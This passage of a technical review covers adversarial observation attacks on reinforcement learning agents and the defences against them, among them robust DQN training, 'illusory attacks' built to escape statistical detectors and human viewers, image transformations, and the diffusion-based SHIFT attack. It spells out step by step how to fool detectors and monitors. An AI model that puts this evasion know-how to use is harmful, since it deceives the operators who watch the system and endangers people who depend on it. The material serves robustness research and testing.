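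Zhang and colleagues' robust PPO agent was trained with the same idea but a different algorithm. In Ant, a simulation in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, it scores 4,292 without an attack. SA-RL, the strongest attack known before PA-AD, reduced this to 2,511, and PA-AD reduced it to −1,296 at the same budget. The agent had looked fairly robust mainly because earlier attacks were too weak. Ant has continuous actions, which no method can certify as unchanged, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a DQN with high certification rates. I would still not trust an uncertified DQN's score under PGD to be close to its worst case.

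Sun and colleagues also use the attack in training, alternating between training the agent and its adversary. They report that this made Atari agents more robust to strong attacks at budgets of up to 3/255.

Besides intercepting observations, a PA-AD adversary must have the victim's weights, and its director must play many games against the victim before it attacks well. An intruder who trained the director on the live system would ruin many games in the process, and someone would probably notice. To avoid this, the intruder would need a copy of the victim and a simulator to train in. None of these requirements is an obstacle for a developer testing an agent, so testing is perhaps the attack's most natural use.

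### Whether robustness has to cost clean reward

Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off. In their toy environment with three states, the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack. A policy that acts at random is worth 50 from each state under attack, while one that always takes the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. No policy is at least as good as every other policy from all three states, so the environment has no optimal policy under attack, and the designer has to decide which states to accept lower values from.

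The adversary in this example can pass off any state as any other. Li and colleagues argue that small perturbations hardly ever have that power. They define a narrower set of permitted observations:

$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}$$

Here $Q^*$ stands for the true Q-values, which a perfect learner would learn. An observation belongs to $B^*(s)$ if the best action for it is also the best action in the true state $s$. If the adversary can only show the agent such observations, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy, so making the agent robust doesn't reduce its performance when there is no attack. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), assumed that small perturbations leave the best action unchanged.

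Almost by definition, a policy that makes the right choice for every permitted observation can't be misled. The argument depends on how often $B^*(s)$ and $B(s)$ differ. Li and colleagues prove that the two differ only near states where two actions tie for best or where the true values jump, and consider such states very rare in complex tasks.

I think this is roughly right for Atari at one grey level, but the proof doesn't quite establish it. If the true values change smoothly, there must be a tie somewhere between a state where up is best and one where down is best, so ties form boundaries, not just isolated points. The theorem also measures rarity by volume in the space of all inputs, but real game frames occupy a tiny part of that space and might lie near the boundaries more often than random images do. A better argument is that changing pixels by one grey level doesn't move the ball.

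$B^*(s)$ is also a rare attempt to express mathematically the idea that an altered observation should still show the same situation. It captures that idea only approximately, since two different situations can call for the same action. Nobody can compute the set for a real game, because that would require the true Q-values.

Even if the best ordinary policy is robust, a DQN that comes close to it may not be. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures closeness. A DQN minimises its average error, which can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong in very small regions of the input space. They construct a case in which a network can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose wrongly in hardly any state, yet every state has an observation within the perturbation budget that misleads it. Limiting the largest error rules out such regions. The result shows that a network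 with a small average error can still be fragile, but it doesn't prove that this is why real DQNs are fragile.

Their agent, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on something close to the largest error:

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|$$

For each stored step $i$, the procedure searches for the permitted picture on which the network's estimate is furthest from its target, which is computed from the true next state. The weights $\alpha_i$ grow exponentially with the error. With Li and colleagues' setting, two steps with errors of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. This loss is meant to keep the Q-values themselves accurate throughout the neighbourhood, whereas SA-DQN's penalty is meant only to keep the same action ranked first.

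Li and colleagues compared it with three other robust agents. RADIAL-DQN, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a loss calculated from interval bounds on the network's outputs. WocaR-DQN, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates the worst value the agent could end up with and trains the agent to avoid it. The table lists rewards with no attack and under PGD at 1/255 and 3/255, for the versions that use bounds in training.

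| Agent | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 33.9 / 0 / 0 | 1,317 / 22 / 0 | 41,492 / 0 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 / 30.0 / 30.2 | 1,236 / 1,232 / 1,209 | 46,372 / 44,960 / 20,910 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 / 1,346 | 46,224 / 45,990 / 42,162 |
| WocaR-DQN | 30.8 / 31.0 / 30.6 | 1,315 / 1,312 / 1,323 | 43,686 / 45,636 / 19,386 |
| CAR-DQN | 33.2 / 33.2 / 32.3 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,332 | 49,398 / 49,456 / 28,588 |

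In Pong, all five agents score 21 without an attack, and the four robust ones score at least 20.5 at both budgets.

RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN recover most of the reward SA-DQN lost in Freeway and match or beat the ordinary agent elsewhere, so robust training clearly doesn't have to reduce clean reward much in these games. It is less clear whether robust training improves clean play, as the RoadRunner column suggests. CAR-DQN started from Zhang and colleagues' ordinary agent, which had trained for 6 million steps, and trained for 4.5 million more. The ordinary agent in the table stopped at 6 million, and Zhang and colleagues note that most DQN papers train for 20 million frames. An ordinary DQN might have improved just as much with the same extra training, but the comparison doesn't include one.

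CAR-DQN isn't the most robust agent in every test. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scores 42,162 under attack at 3/255, compared with 28,588 for CAR-DQN. At 1/255, 99.4% of RADIAL-DQN's actions are certified, compared with 76.0% of CAR-DQN's. CAR-DQN's advantage is clearer when it and SA-DQN both use PGD as their solver. In RoadRunner at 1/255, the PGD version of CAR-DQN scores 43,286 under attack, and that of SA-DQN scores 20,482.

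This comparison did not use the strongest attacks available. Li and colleagues used PA-AD on their PPO agents but tested the DQNs with PGD and with Huang and colleagues' best-action attack. At 5/255 in Pong, RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21.0 under PGD but only 4.9 under the best-action attack. In BankHeist, it scored 1,093 and 733 respectively. Both attacks have the same aim, and PGD searches in ten steps, so it should have done at least as much damage. PGD evidently missed more damaging perturbations, and some of the rewards in the table are probably too high.

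For agents that learn a policy directly, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that optimality and robustness still conflict in practice, even if they agree in theory. The DQN results are more encouraging, but they come from four games, and all the agents were trained with a budget of one grey level, well below what a person could see. SA-DQN's RoadRunner score barely changes at one level, but it falls by more than half at three and to 3,074 at five. An adversary could therefore defeat the agent with a change that most viewers would still be unlikely to notice.

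## Attacks that preserve the statistics of what the agent sees

SA-DQN's certificates, like most of the budgets in this literature, apply to one frame at a time. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) object in *Illusory Attacks* that each altered frame can stay within a small budget while the frames together form a sequence the environment would not produce.

Suppose the cart in CartPole is moving right at 0.5 metres per second. The simulation updates every 0.02 seconds, so the cart should advance 0.01 metres per step. An adversary adds 0.05 metres to one position reading and subtracts 0.05 metres from the next. Each reading is close to the truth, but the cart seems to jump 0.09 metres to the left while its velocity reading is still to the right. A program that checks the readings against the physics would detect this, and a person watching might notice it too.

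Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how easily anyone could detect an adversary from the whole sequence. They call test-time attacks that stay within this limit "illusory attacks."

### What the best detector can do

A detector has to decide whether there is no adversary and the observations come from a distribution $P_1$, or there is one and they come from $P_2$. It can raise a false alarm, with probability $\alpha$, or miss an attack, with probability $\beta$. The best possible test raises the alarm when the observations are sufficiently more probable under $P_2$ than under $P_1$.

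The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio when there is no attack:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)=\mathbb E_{q\sim P_1}\big[\log P_1(q)-\log P_2(q)\big]$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also limits every detector's error rates:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)$$

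The left side is zero only when $\alpha=1-\beta$, meaning the alarm sounds as often without an attack as with one. So when the divergence is zero, no detector does better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are then 1/2, but they only have to add up to 1. For example, a detector that never sounds the alarm has no false alarms and misses every attack.

If the divergence is positive, it determines how much evidence a detector needs. To keep both error rates at 3%, the detector needs a total divergence of at least 3.27, measured with natural logarithms. Divergences from independent episodes add up, so if each episode contributes 0.1, the detector needs at least 33 episodes. An attack with a small positive divergence can stay hidden for a while, but a detector that observes enough episodes will eventually find it.

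### A bound on detectability

Write $\rho$ for the distribution of everything the victim sees and does over an episode without an attack, and $\rho^\nu$ for the same distribution under an adversary $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb E_\nu\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\rho^\nu)\le\epsilon$$

This $\epsilon$ bounds how detectable the attack is, not how much any pixel changes. A perfect illusory attack alters the observations but still has a divergence of zero. Because each new observation has to fit the earlier ones, the adversary's choice depends on everything the victim has seen and done, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model it depends only on the current state.

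An attack can meet one kind of limit and far exceed the other. If every frame of a Pong game carries an FGSM pattern of one grey level, a viewer probably won't notice the pattern, but clean games don't produce such frames, so the divergence is infinite. Showing the agent a frame from a different rally could turn some pixels from black to white and leave the divergence at zero, provided that the substituted rallies unfold normally and occur as often as they do in clean games.

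A small $\epsilon$ also doesn't guarantee that every attacked episode is hard to spot. An adversary could leave 90% of episodes unaltered and show an impossible picture in the rest. The divergence would be only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, even though a detector could identify every altered episode with certainty.

The distribution $\rho$ leaves out rewards because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent has no separate reward signal and can judge how well it is doing only from what it observes. This assumption is reasonable for a fully trained DQN, which doesn't need rewards to act, but not for one that is still learning.

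### The two-state example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that lasts one step. It starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward. Without an attack, its expected return is 1.

An ordinary adversary always reports the wrong state, so the victim always picks the wrong action and its return falls to 0. But the victim now observes the first state two thirds of the time instead of one third, so the divergence is $\tfrac13\ln 2$, or about 0.23 per round. A detector could count how often each state is observed and stop when one count leads by five. It would be right 32 times out of 33, after about 14 rounds on average.

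The perfect illusory attack always misreports the first state and misreports the second half the time. The victim therefore observes the first state with probability

$$\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$$

which is the same as without an attack. The victim's expected return is 1/6. All three returns follow if the right action pays 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and the wrong action pays nothing:

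$$\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1,\qquad \tfrac13\cdot0+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

No attack with zero divergence can do better here. If the adversary misreports the first state with probability $x$, it must misreport the second with probability $x/2$ to keep the observed frequencies unchanged, and $x$ can't exceed 1. An undetectable adversary can therefore do at most five sixths of the possible damage. When Franzmeyer and colleagues trained adversaries on this example, those with a larger $\epsilon$ did more harm.

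The attack also depends on hiding the rewards from the victim. With these payoffs, a victim that chooses correctly never receives 0 unless it is attacked, so if it could see its rewards, it could detect from the first 0 that something was wrong.

### A balanced pole that isn't there

The same idea works in longer tasks if the starting states are symmetric. A CartPole episode begins with the pole nearly upright and as likely to lean left as right. The perfect illusory attack goes as follows:

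1. The adversary reads the true starting state and shows the victim its mirror image, so a pole leaning slightly right appears to lean slightly left.
2. The victim pushes the cart left, which would steady the pole it sees but makes the real one lean further.
3. The adversary applies the victim's action to its own simulation of the mirrored pole and shows the victim the result.
4. It repeats step 3 until the real episode ends.

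The victim sees a pole that responds correctly to every push, while the real pole falls over. The average score drops from 500 to 30.1. The adversary needs an accurate simulator and access to the victim's actions, but not gradients or the victim's weights.

The end of the episode could still reveal the attack. A competent agent's episode normally runs for 500 steps, whereas this one stops after about 30 with the pole apparently upright. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the issue in theory by assuming that episodes never end. In practice, an operator would learn of the attack when the real pole fell, and by then the attack would have succeeded.

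### Training an attack to obey the physics

A perfect illusory attack may not exist, and where one does, mirroring the start may not do much harm. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also train adversaries by reinforcement learning, using a method called dual ascent. It puts a price $\lambda$ on detectability and alternates between two updates:

$$\nu\leftarrow\arg\min_\nu\ \mathbb E_\nu\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]+\lambda\,\big(\mathrm{KL}-\epsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\epsilon),\,0\big)$$

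The first improves the attack at the current price. The second raises the price if the attack is too detectable and lowers it if there is room to spare, with $\eta$ setting the speed. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$ in the first update, which would reward the adversary for being easier to detect.)

The divergence between whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so the experiments replace it with the average prediction error over the last 50 steps. At each step, the training procedure predicts the next observation from the last one the victim saw and the action it took. The error is the squared distance between this prediction and the observation the adversary shows the victim.

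This is a considerable simplification. The physics in these simulations is deterministic after a random start, so an adversary that always departs from it, even slightly, has infinite divergence in the strict sense. The trained attacks are therefore only approximately illusory. Their small prediction error should make them hard to spot, but the theorem about detectors doesn't cover them.

### What the detector caught

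The victims were PPO agents trained on CartPole and three other simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent keeps a pendulum upright. In Hopper, it makes a one-legged robot move forward, and in HalfCheetah, it does the same with a two-legged robot.

The detector came from Haider and colleagues' 2023 work on unusual observations in reinforcement learning. It gives each step an anomaly score based on a learned model of how the environment normally behaves. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a rule that accumulates these scores and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. They tuned the rule to give false alarms in about 3% of clean episodes.

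For comparison, they ran SA-RL (which they call SA-MDP, after the model behind it), the attack in which a second agent learns to choose the altered observations. SA-RL and the trained illusory attack could each change observations by an L2 norm of at most 0.2, after scaling the observations by their largest absolute value. The perfect attack had no limit. The table gives the victim's average reward, with the share of episodes in which the detector raised the alarm in brackets.

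| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The trained illusory attack did nearly as much harm as SA-RL in CartPole and 66% to 71% as much in the other three tasks. The perfect attack did relatively little harm in Hopper, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the agent moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

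Smaller perturbations did not hide the ordinary attacks. With the budget cut to 0.05, the detector still caught SA-RL in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. In CartPole, it also caught a minimum-norm attack in 87% of episodes, although that attack lowered the score only from 500 to 485. This is good evidence for the objection to per-frame budgets, since a program can detect an attack that is too weak to do much damage.

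The low detection rates for the trained illusory attack are less conclusive, because the adversary learned to keep each observation close to what a model of the environment predicts, and the detector measures departures from such a model. A detector that measured something else might do better. The 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah might also reveal the attack. Clean episodes set off the alarm 3.1% of the time, so the chance of 100 clean episodes in a row without an alarm is only about 4%, and a defender who kept count might become suspicious.

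Franzmeyer and colleagues also rank the attacks by the damage they do multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. SA-RL scores close to zero on this measure, and illusory attacks score higher. The calculation assumes that detection prevents all the damage. But a CartPole episode under SA-RL lasts about nine steps, less than a fifth of a second, and an alarm raised after the pole has fallen can't prevent the damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have a safe fallback to switch to.

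### Ten viewers

The researchers then asked ten graduate-level students, who did not know the purpose of the study, to look for attacks. Each participant watched an introductory video of the unattacked system. They then saw 18 clips of Pendulum (100 frames each) and 24 clips of CartPole (10 frames each), and marked whether each clip showed the same system as the introduction. Papernot and colleagues had asked people only which digit they saw, so this study comes much closer to testing whether viewers notice tampering.

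| Clips | Share marked as a different system |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| Trained illusory attack | 32.4% |
| SA-RL | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

Participants recognised the ordinary attacks fairly reliably, but marked illusory clips about as often as clean ones, with no statistically significant difference between those two rates. For this study, the adversary's training included an extra penalty on the largest single departure from the predicted observation, so the attack differed slightly from the one in the detector tests.

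The study is too small to show that the rates are equal. If the answers were independent, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The published percentages also fit nine sets of answers better than ten, so one participant's answers may be missing. The task was hard even without an adversary, since people rejected a third of the clean clips. Ten frames of CartPole cover a fifth of a second of simulated time, and someone who watched longer or knew the system well might do better.

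### From seventeen numbers to a screen

None of these victims was a DQN or played Atari. Each observation was a list of at most 17 numbers, while the usual Atari network takes 28,224 as input. The CartPole result would probably hold for a DQN playing CartPole, because the mirrored pole would mislead any agent that had learned to balance it.

Images are a bigger obstacle. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, whose own attack aligns altered images with the agent's history, object that illusory attacks do not scale to high-dimensional image input. Franzmeyer and colleagues' own discussion of the estimation problem points the same way. With $N$ samples of $d$-dimensional data, they give the error of the relevant density estimates as proportional to

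$$N^{-4/(4+d)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data in CartPole, where $d=4$, and 38 times as much for an observation of 17 numbers. For one of 28,224 pixel values, it would take about $10^{2124}$ times as much. Real game frames occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the practical problem is smaller, but counting transitions is still impractical.

An adversary can avoid the estimation if it has a copy of the game. It could run a second game of Pong with its own random start, feed the victim's actions into it and show the victim the resulting frames. These frames would have exactly the right statistics, but the victim would be moving its real paddle in response to a ball from the other game. This attack does less damage than choosing the deception to suit the true state. In the two-state example, showing a random state with the right frequencies leaves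 the victim with a return of 4/9, compared with 1/6 under the best perfect attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test such an attack on images, and it would fail in a game that always started the same way and had no randomness.

### Protecting the channel

Franzmeyer and colleagues argue for protecting hardware and communication channels as well, because software defences are limited. Making the victim more robust helped little at the larger budget, where SA-RL achieved 87% of the maximum damage against ordinary agents and 79% against agents that had trained alongside an adversary. Detection is also limited, because a perfect illusory attack leaves nothing in the observations for a detector to find, however good its model. The remaining option is to stop the adversary from controlling everything the victim sees.

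They tested a partial version of this in CartPole, protecting either the cart's readings or the pole's from the adversary. Agents trained under attack learned to use the protected readings, and the pole's helped more than the cart's. This makes sense, since a protected reading is useful only if it bears on the decision, and the pole's lean largely determines which way to push.

In the Pong example, the score could serve as such a channel. Behzadan and Munir's man in the middle can't alter it, so a monitor would see the agent losing points in rallies it appeared to be winning. That would reveal the attack without pixel analysis, though only after the agent had lost a few points.

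Cryptographic signatures protect the agent more directly. If the camera signs each frame, the agent's software can reject any frame altered in transit, even by one grey level, so the adversary gains nothing from keeping its perturbations small. The signature has to cover the time as well as the image, or the adversary could replay old frames with valid signatures. Signing doesn't help if the adversary controls the camera, because the camera would then sign the false images.

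## Attacks that change what the frame shows

Rotating a game frame by one degree changes many of its pixels by far more than the one grey level that SA-DQN trains agents to resist, yet the frame still shows the same situation in the game. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) used such changes to argue that agents trained to resist bounded noise aren't robust in general. A later attack, SHIFT, redraws the frame to show a different situation.

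### Tilting, blurring and brightening

Korkmaz trained Double DQNs, a variant of DQN, on five Atari games and altered their frames in six simple ways. None of the six needs the victim's weights. For comparison, Korkmaz also ran Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which does need them. The measure of damage was

$$I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{minimum score}}$$

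so an impact of 1 means that the agent lost everything it could lose. In Pong, that is a fall from 21 to −21.

Korkmaz used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) to measure how different the altered frame looks. LPIPS feeds the original and altered frames to a network trained for a visual task such as recognising objects, and adds up the differences between the network's activations at several layers. The distance is 0 for identical images, and Korkmaz treats it as a good approximation of human perception. Each cell below gives the impact and then the LPIPS distance, averaged over ten runs.

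| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.98 / 0.066 | 0.45 / 0.262 | 1.00 / 0.613 | 0.93 / 0.271 | 0.57 / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 / 0.031 | 0.91 / 0.011 | 1.00 / 0.219 | 0.95 / 0.215 | 0.66 / 0.105 |
| Blur | 0.98 / 0.167 | 0.64 / 0.071 | 1.00 / 0.035 | 0.95 / 0.144 | 0.59 / 0.201 |
| Rotation (1.4 to 5 degrees) | 1.00 / 0.052 | 0.64 / 0.028 | 0.99 / 0.102 | 0.94 / 0.042 | 0.58 / 0.102 |
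| Shift (up to 2 pixels each way) | 0.99 / 0.049 | 0.87 / 0.065 | 1.00 / 0.246 | 0.94 / 0.095 | 0.62 / 0.117 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.88 / 0.133 | 0.96 / 0.251 | 0.80 / 0.225 | 0.58 / 0.159 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 / 0.040 | 0.87 / 0.012 | 1.00 / 0.014 | 0.97 / 0.042 | 0.62 / 0.044 |

Changing the perspective, which moved the corners of the frame by at most three pixels, did at least as much damage as the optimised attack in every game and had a smaller LPIPS distance. The strength of each change varies from game to game, so an adversary would presumably have to test settings on some agent first.

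Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents in BankHeist and Pong. The impact was at least 0.8 in every case except blurring in BankHeist, which hardly affected SA-DQN. The agents' robustness to one grey level of noise didn't extend to these changes. Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that ordinary agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones, based on tests that varied the strength of the changes. Raising the brightness setting from 3.1 to 20 had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent, but the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed. If those numbers are grey levels, even the weakest change was about three times as large as the noise SA-DQN was trained to resist.

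Korkmaz's earlier *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* suggests why brightness might be a weak point. It used Carlini and Wagner's method to find the smallest perturbation that changed an agent's action. For SA-DQN, these perturbations had more of their energy at low spatial frequencies, that is, in smooth patterns over broad areas. So training against fine noise may shift an agent's weakness to broad changes. The perturbations also stayed below one grey level, and the paper concludes that they overcome SA-DQN's certified defence. But no perturbation within the bound can change a certified action, so these must have been found on frames or agents without certificates.

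Xiaolin Sun and colleagues (not the group behind PA-AD) got mixed results when they compared an ordinary DQN with SA-DQN under four of Korkmaz's changes. In Pong, the ordinary DQN scored −20 and SA-DQN scored −18 under a one-degree rotation, but when the brightness and contrast were changed, the ordinary DQN scored −21 and SA-DQN scored 11. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better than the ordinary DQN under blur and worse under rotation.

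Their measurements also give reason to doubt that such changes are harder to see than noise. In Freeway, a one-degree rotation had an LPIPS distance of 0.035, compared with 0.0018 for PGD at one grey level. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had a distance of 0.613 in Pong, may have been unusually visible for a noise attack.

### Defences that clean the frame

None of Korkmaz's changes moves the Pong ball relative to the paddles, so a defence that can recover the original picture can defeat them. Diffusion models are good at this. Training adds noise to clean images and teaches a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then remove noise in steps until a clean image remains.

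A defence called DMBP uses a diffusion model while the agent is playing to reconstruct the true frame from the altered one and other recent observations. DP-DQN, from *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), combines a diffusion model with an agent that has learned to act pessimistically. The agent uses its history to infer a set of possible true states, called its belief, and chooses actions that allow for the worst of them.

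These defences withstand a lot of noise. DP-DQN still scored 29 in Freeway under PGD at 15 grey levels, compared with 34 for an unattacked DQN. DMBP scored 14.6 in Pong under a one-degree rotation and, after extra training on rotated and shifted frames, 20 under a three-degree rotation. Sun and colleagues argue that these results make the defences look stronger than they are. Bounded noise rarely changes what an image depicts, so the denoiser can still find the true scene.

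### Four properties of a false frame

SHIFT, which Sun and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, replaces the scene instead of covering it with noise. Its definitions start from the set of valid states, which are all the states an agent could reach by playing from the start of the game.

- A frame is **realistic** if it lies within a small Euclidean distance of some valid state.
- It is **semantics-changing** if its nearest valid state is not the true one.
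- It is **history-aligned** if its nearest valid state could have followed from the last few frames the victim saw.
- A run of frames is **trajectory-faithful** if its total Euclidean distance from the true frames stays below a limit.

The second definition is very broad. A Pong frame that differed from the true frame only in the displayed score would qualify, although the score shouldn't affect where the paddle goes. Trajectory faithfulness still limits the norm of the change, but the limit covers several frames together and lets a few pixels change completely. Nobody has a full list of the valid states in these games, so Sun and colleagues can't check the definitions directly and rely on approximations.

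### Drawing the frame

Before the attack, the adversary trains a diffusion model on clean play to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The adversary also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and then rebuilds it, using only clean frames. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds unusual frames badly, and its error indicates how unusual a frame is.

To produce one false frame, the adversary does the following:

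1. It starts from random noise and supplies the diffusion model with a history.
2. The model removes part of the noise. It makes one prediction of the noise with the history, $\epsilon_{h}$, and one without it, $\epsilon_{0}$, and combines them as $\Gamma\epsilon_{h}+(1-\Gamma)\epsilon_{0}$, where $\Gamma$ sets how closely the frame should follow the history.
3. The adversary pushes the emerging frame $\tilde s$ in the direction that lowers $Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(\tilde s))$.
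4. It adjusts the frame again to reduce the autoencoder's error.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the frame is finished, which takes five rounds, and passes the frame to the victim.

The expression in step 3 combines the true state $s_t$ with the action $\pi(\tilde s)$ that the victim would choose on seeing the false frame. A low value means the false frame leads the victim to take a harmful action in the true state. Without this step, the model would just accurately predict the true next frame.

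As with FGSM, however, the gradient in step 3 is almost always zero for a DQN that takes its best action. The implementation presumably uses a smoothed version of the agent's choice, but the paper doesn't describe one. The theorem behind this step also uses the logarithm of the Q-value, which is undefined when the Q-value is negative, as it often is for a losing Pong player. The published algorithm omits the logarithm, though.

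### The pedestrian crossing

The attack has two versions, which give the diffusion model different histories. In Sun and colleagues' example, a car approaching a crossing should brake because a pedestrian is in the road.

SHIFT-O uses the true history to draw the street as it is but without the pedestrian, so the car drives on. SHIFT-I uses the history the victim has been shown, including earlier false frames, to build up an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing, so the car again drives on and hits the pedestrian. SHIFT-I resembles the illusory attacks on CartPole, but it is trained to generate plausible images, not to match the exact statistics of clean play.

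The adversary chooses when to attack based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, much as Lin and colleagues did in their timed attack. At an attack frequency of 0.25, it steers at most a quarter of the steps. Between attacks, SHIFT-O passes on the true frame. SHIFT-I can't do that because the true frame would be inconsistent with the imaginary ones it has already shown, so it keeps generating imaginary frames without steering them. SHIFT-I therefore tampers with the feed more often than the attack frequency indicates.

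### Scores under SHIFT

The table gives average returns over ten runs, first at an attack frequency of 1.0 and then at 0.25. An unattacked DQN scores 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 19.6 | 12.2 / 6.2 | 9.8 / 20.8 | 6.2 / 10.0 |
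| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.4 / 27.6 | 19.4 / 19.6 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 3.7 / 8.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | 20.2 / 20.8 | 5.2 / 20.7 | 5.1 / 7.5 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | 15.0 / 17.2 | 0.9 / 20.7 | 0.6 / 3.9 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 28.0 | 10.6 / 7.4 | 18.8 / 17.8 | 4.8 / 10.5 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | −20.6 / −20.2 | 22.0 / 31.0 | 19.2 / 14.6 | 20.8 / 22.8 | 6.2 / 9.4 |

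No defence was effective in Pong. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, SHIFT-I at full frequency reduced every agent's score to zero, except that CAR-DQN scored 260 in RoadRunner. In the shooting game Doom, where an ordinary DQN scores 75 without an attack, SHIFT-I at full frequency reduced every agent's score to below −300. SHIFT-O, the timed version, did much less damage in Doom at a frequency of 0.25, leaving most agents with scores between 55 and 65.

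Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT lowers rewards by more than 50%. In Freeway, DMBP scored 22.0 when SHIFT-O attacked every step, about a third below its unattacked score of 34.1, and 31.0 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps. The paper gives no unattacked scores for the other four defended DQNs, so their exact losses are unknown.

Against the ordinary DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP, SHIFT-I did more harm in Freeway when it steered fewer frames. The DMBP agent scored 19.2 when SHIFT-I steered every frame and 13.8 when it steered 15% of them. Against the other three agents, steering every frame did only slightly more harm than steering a quarter of them. Much of the damage may therefore come from the imaginary game itself and not from the guidance by Q-values. An agent that sees different traffic from what it is crossing will get hit even if nobody chose the false traffic to mislead it. Running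 SHIFT-I with the guidance switched off throughout would show how much the steering adds, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The agents also receive a single frame at a time, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did. When SHIFT-O began, a DQN that takes a stack of four frames would receive three with a pedestrian and a fourth without, and it isn't clear how it would react.

### What the similarity scores measure

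Sun and colleagues measure stealth in four ways. The first is reconstruction error, which is the autoencoder's error on the frame. The second is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one shown frame into the next by moving brightness around. A sudden jump between frames raises this distance. The third is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the shown frame with the true frame in local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 if the two are identical. The fourth is LPIPS. The table gives results against DP-DQN in Freeway.

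| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein (×10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 grey level | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 |
| PGD, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 |
| PA-AD, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 |
| Rotation, 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.8237 | 0.0351 |
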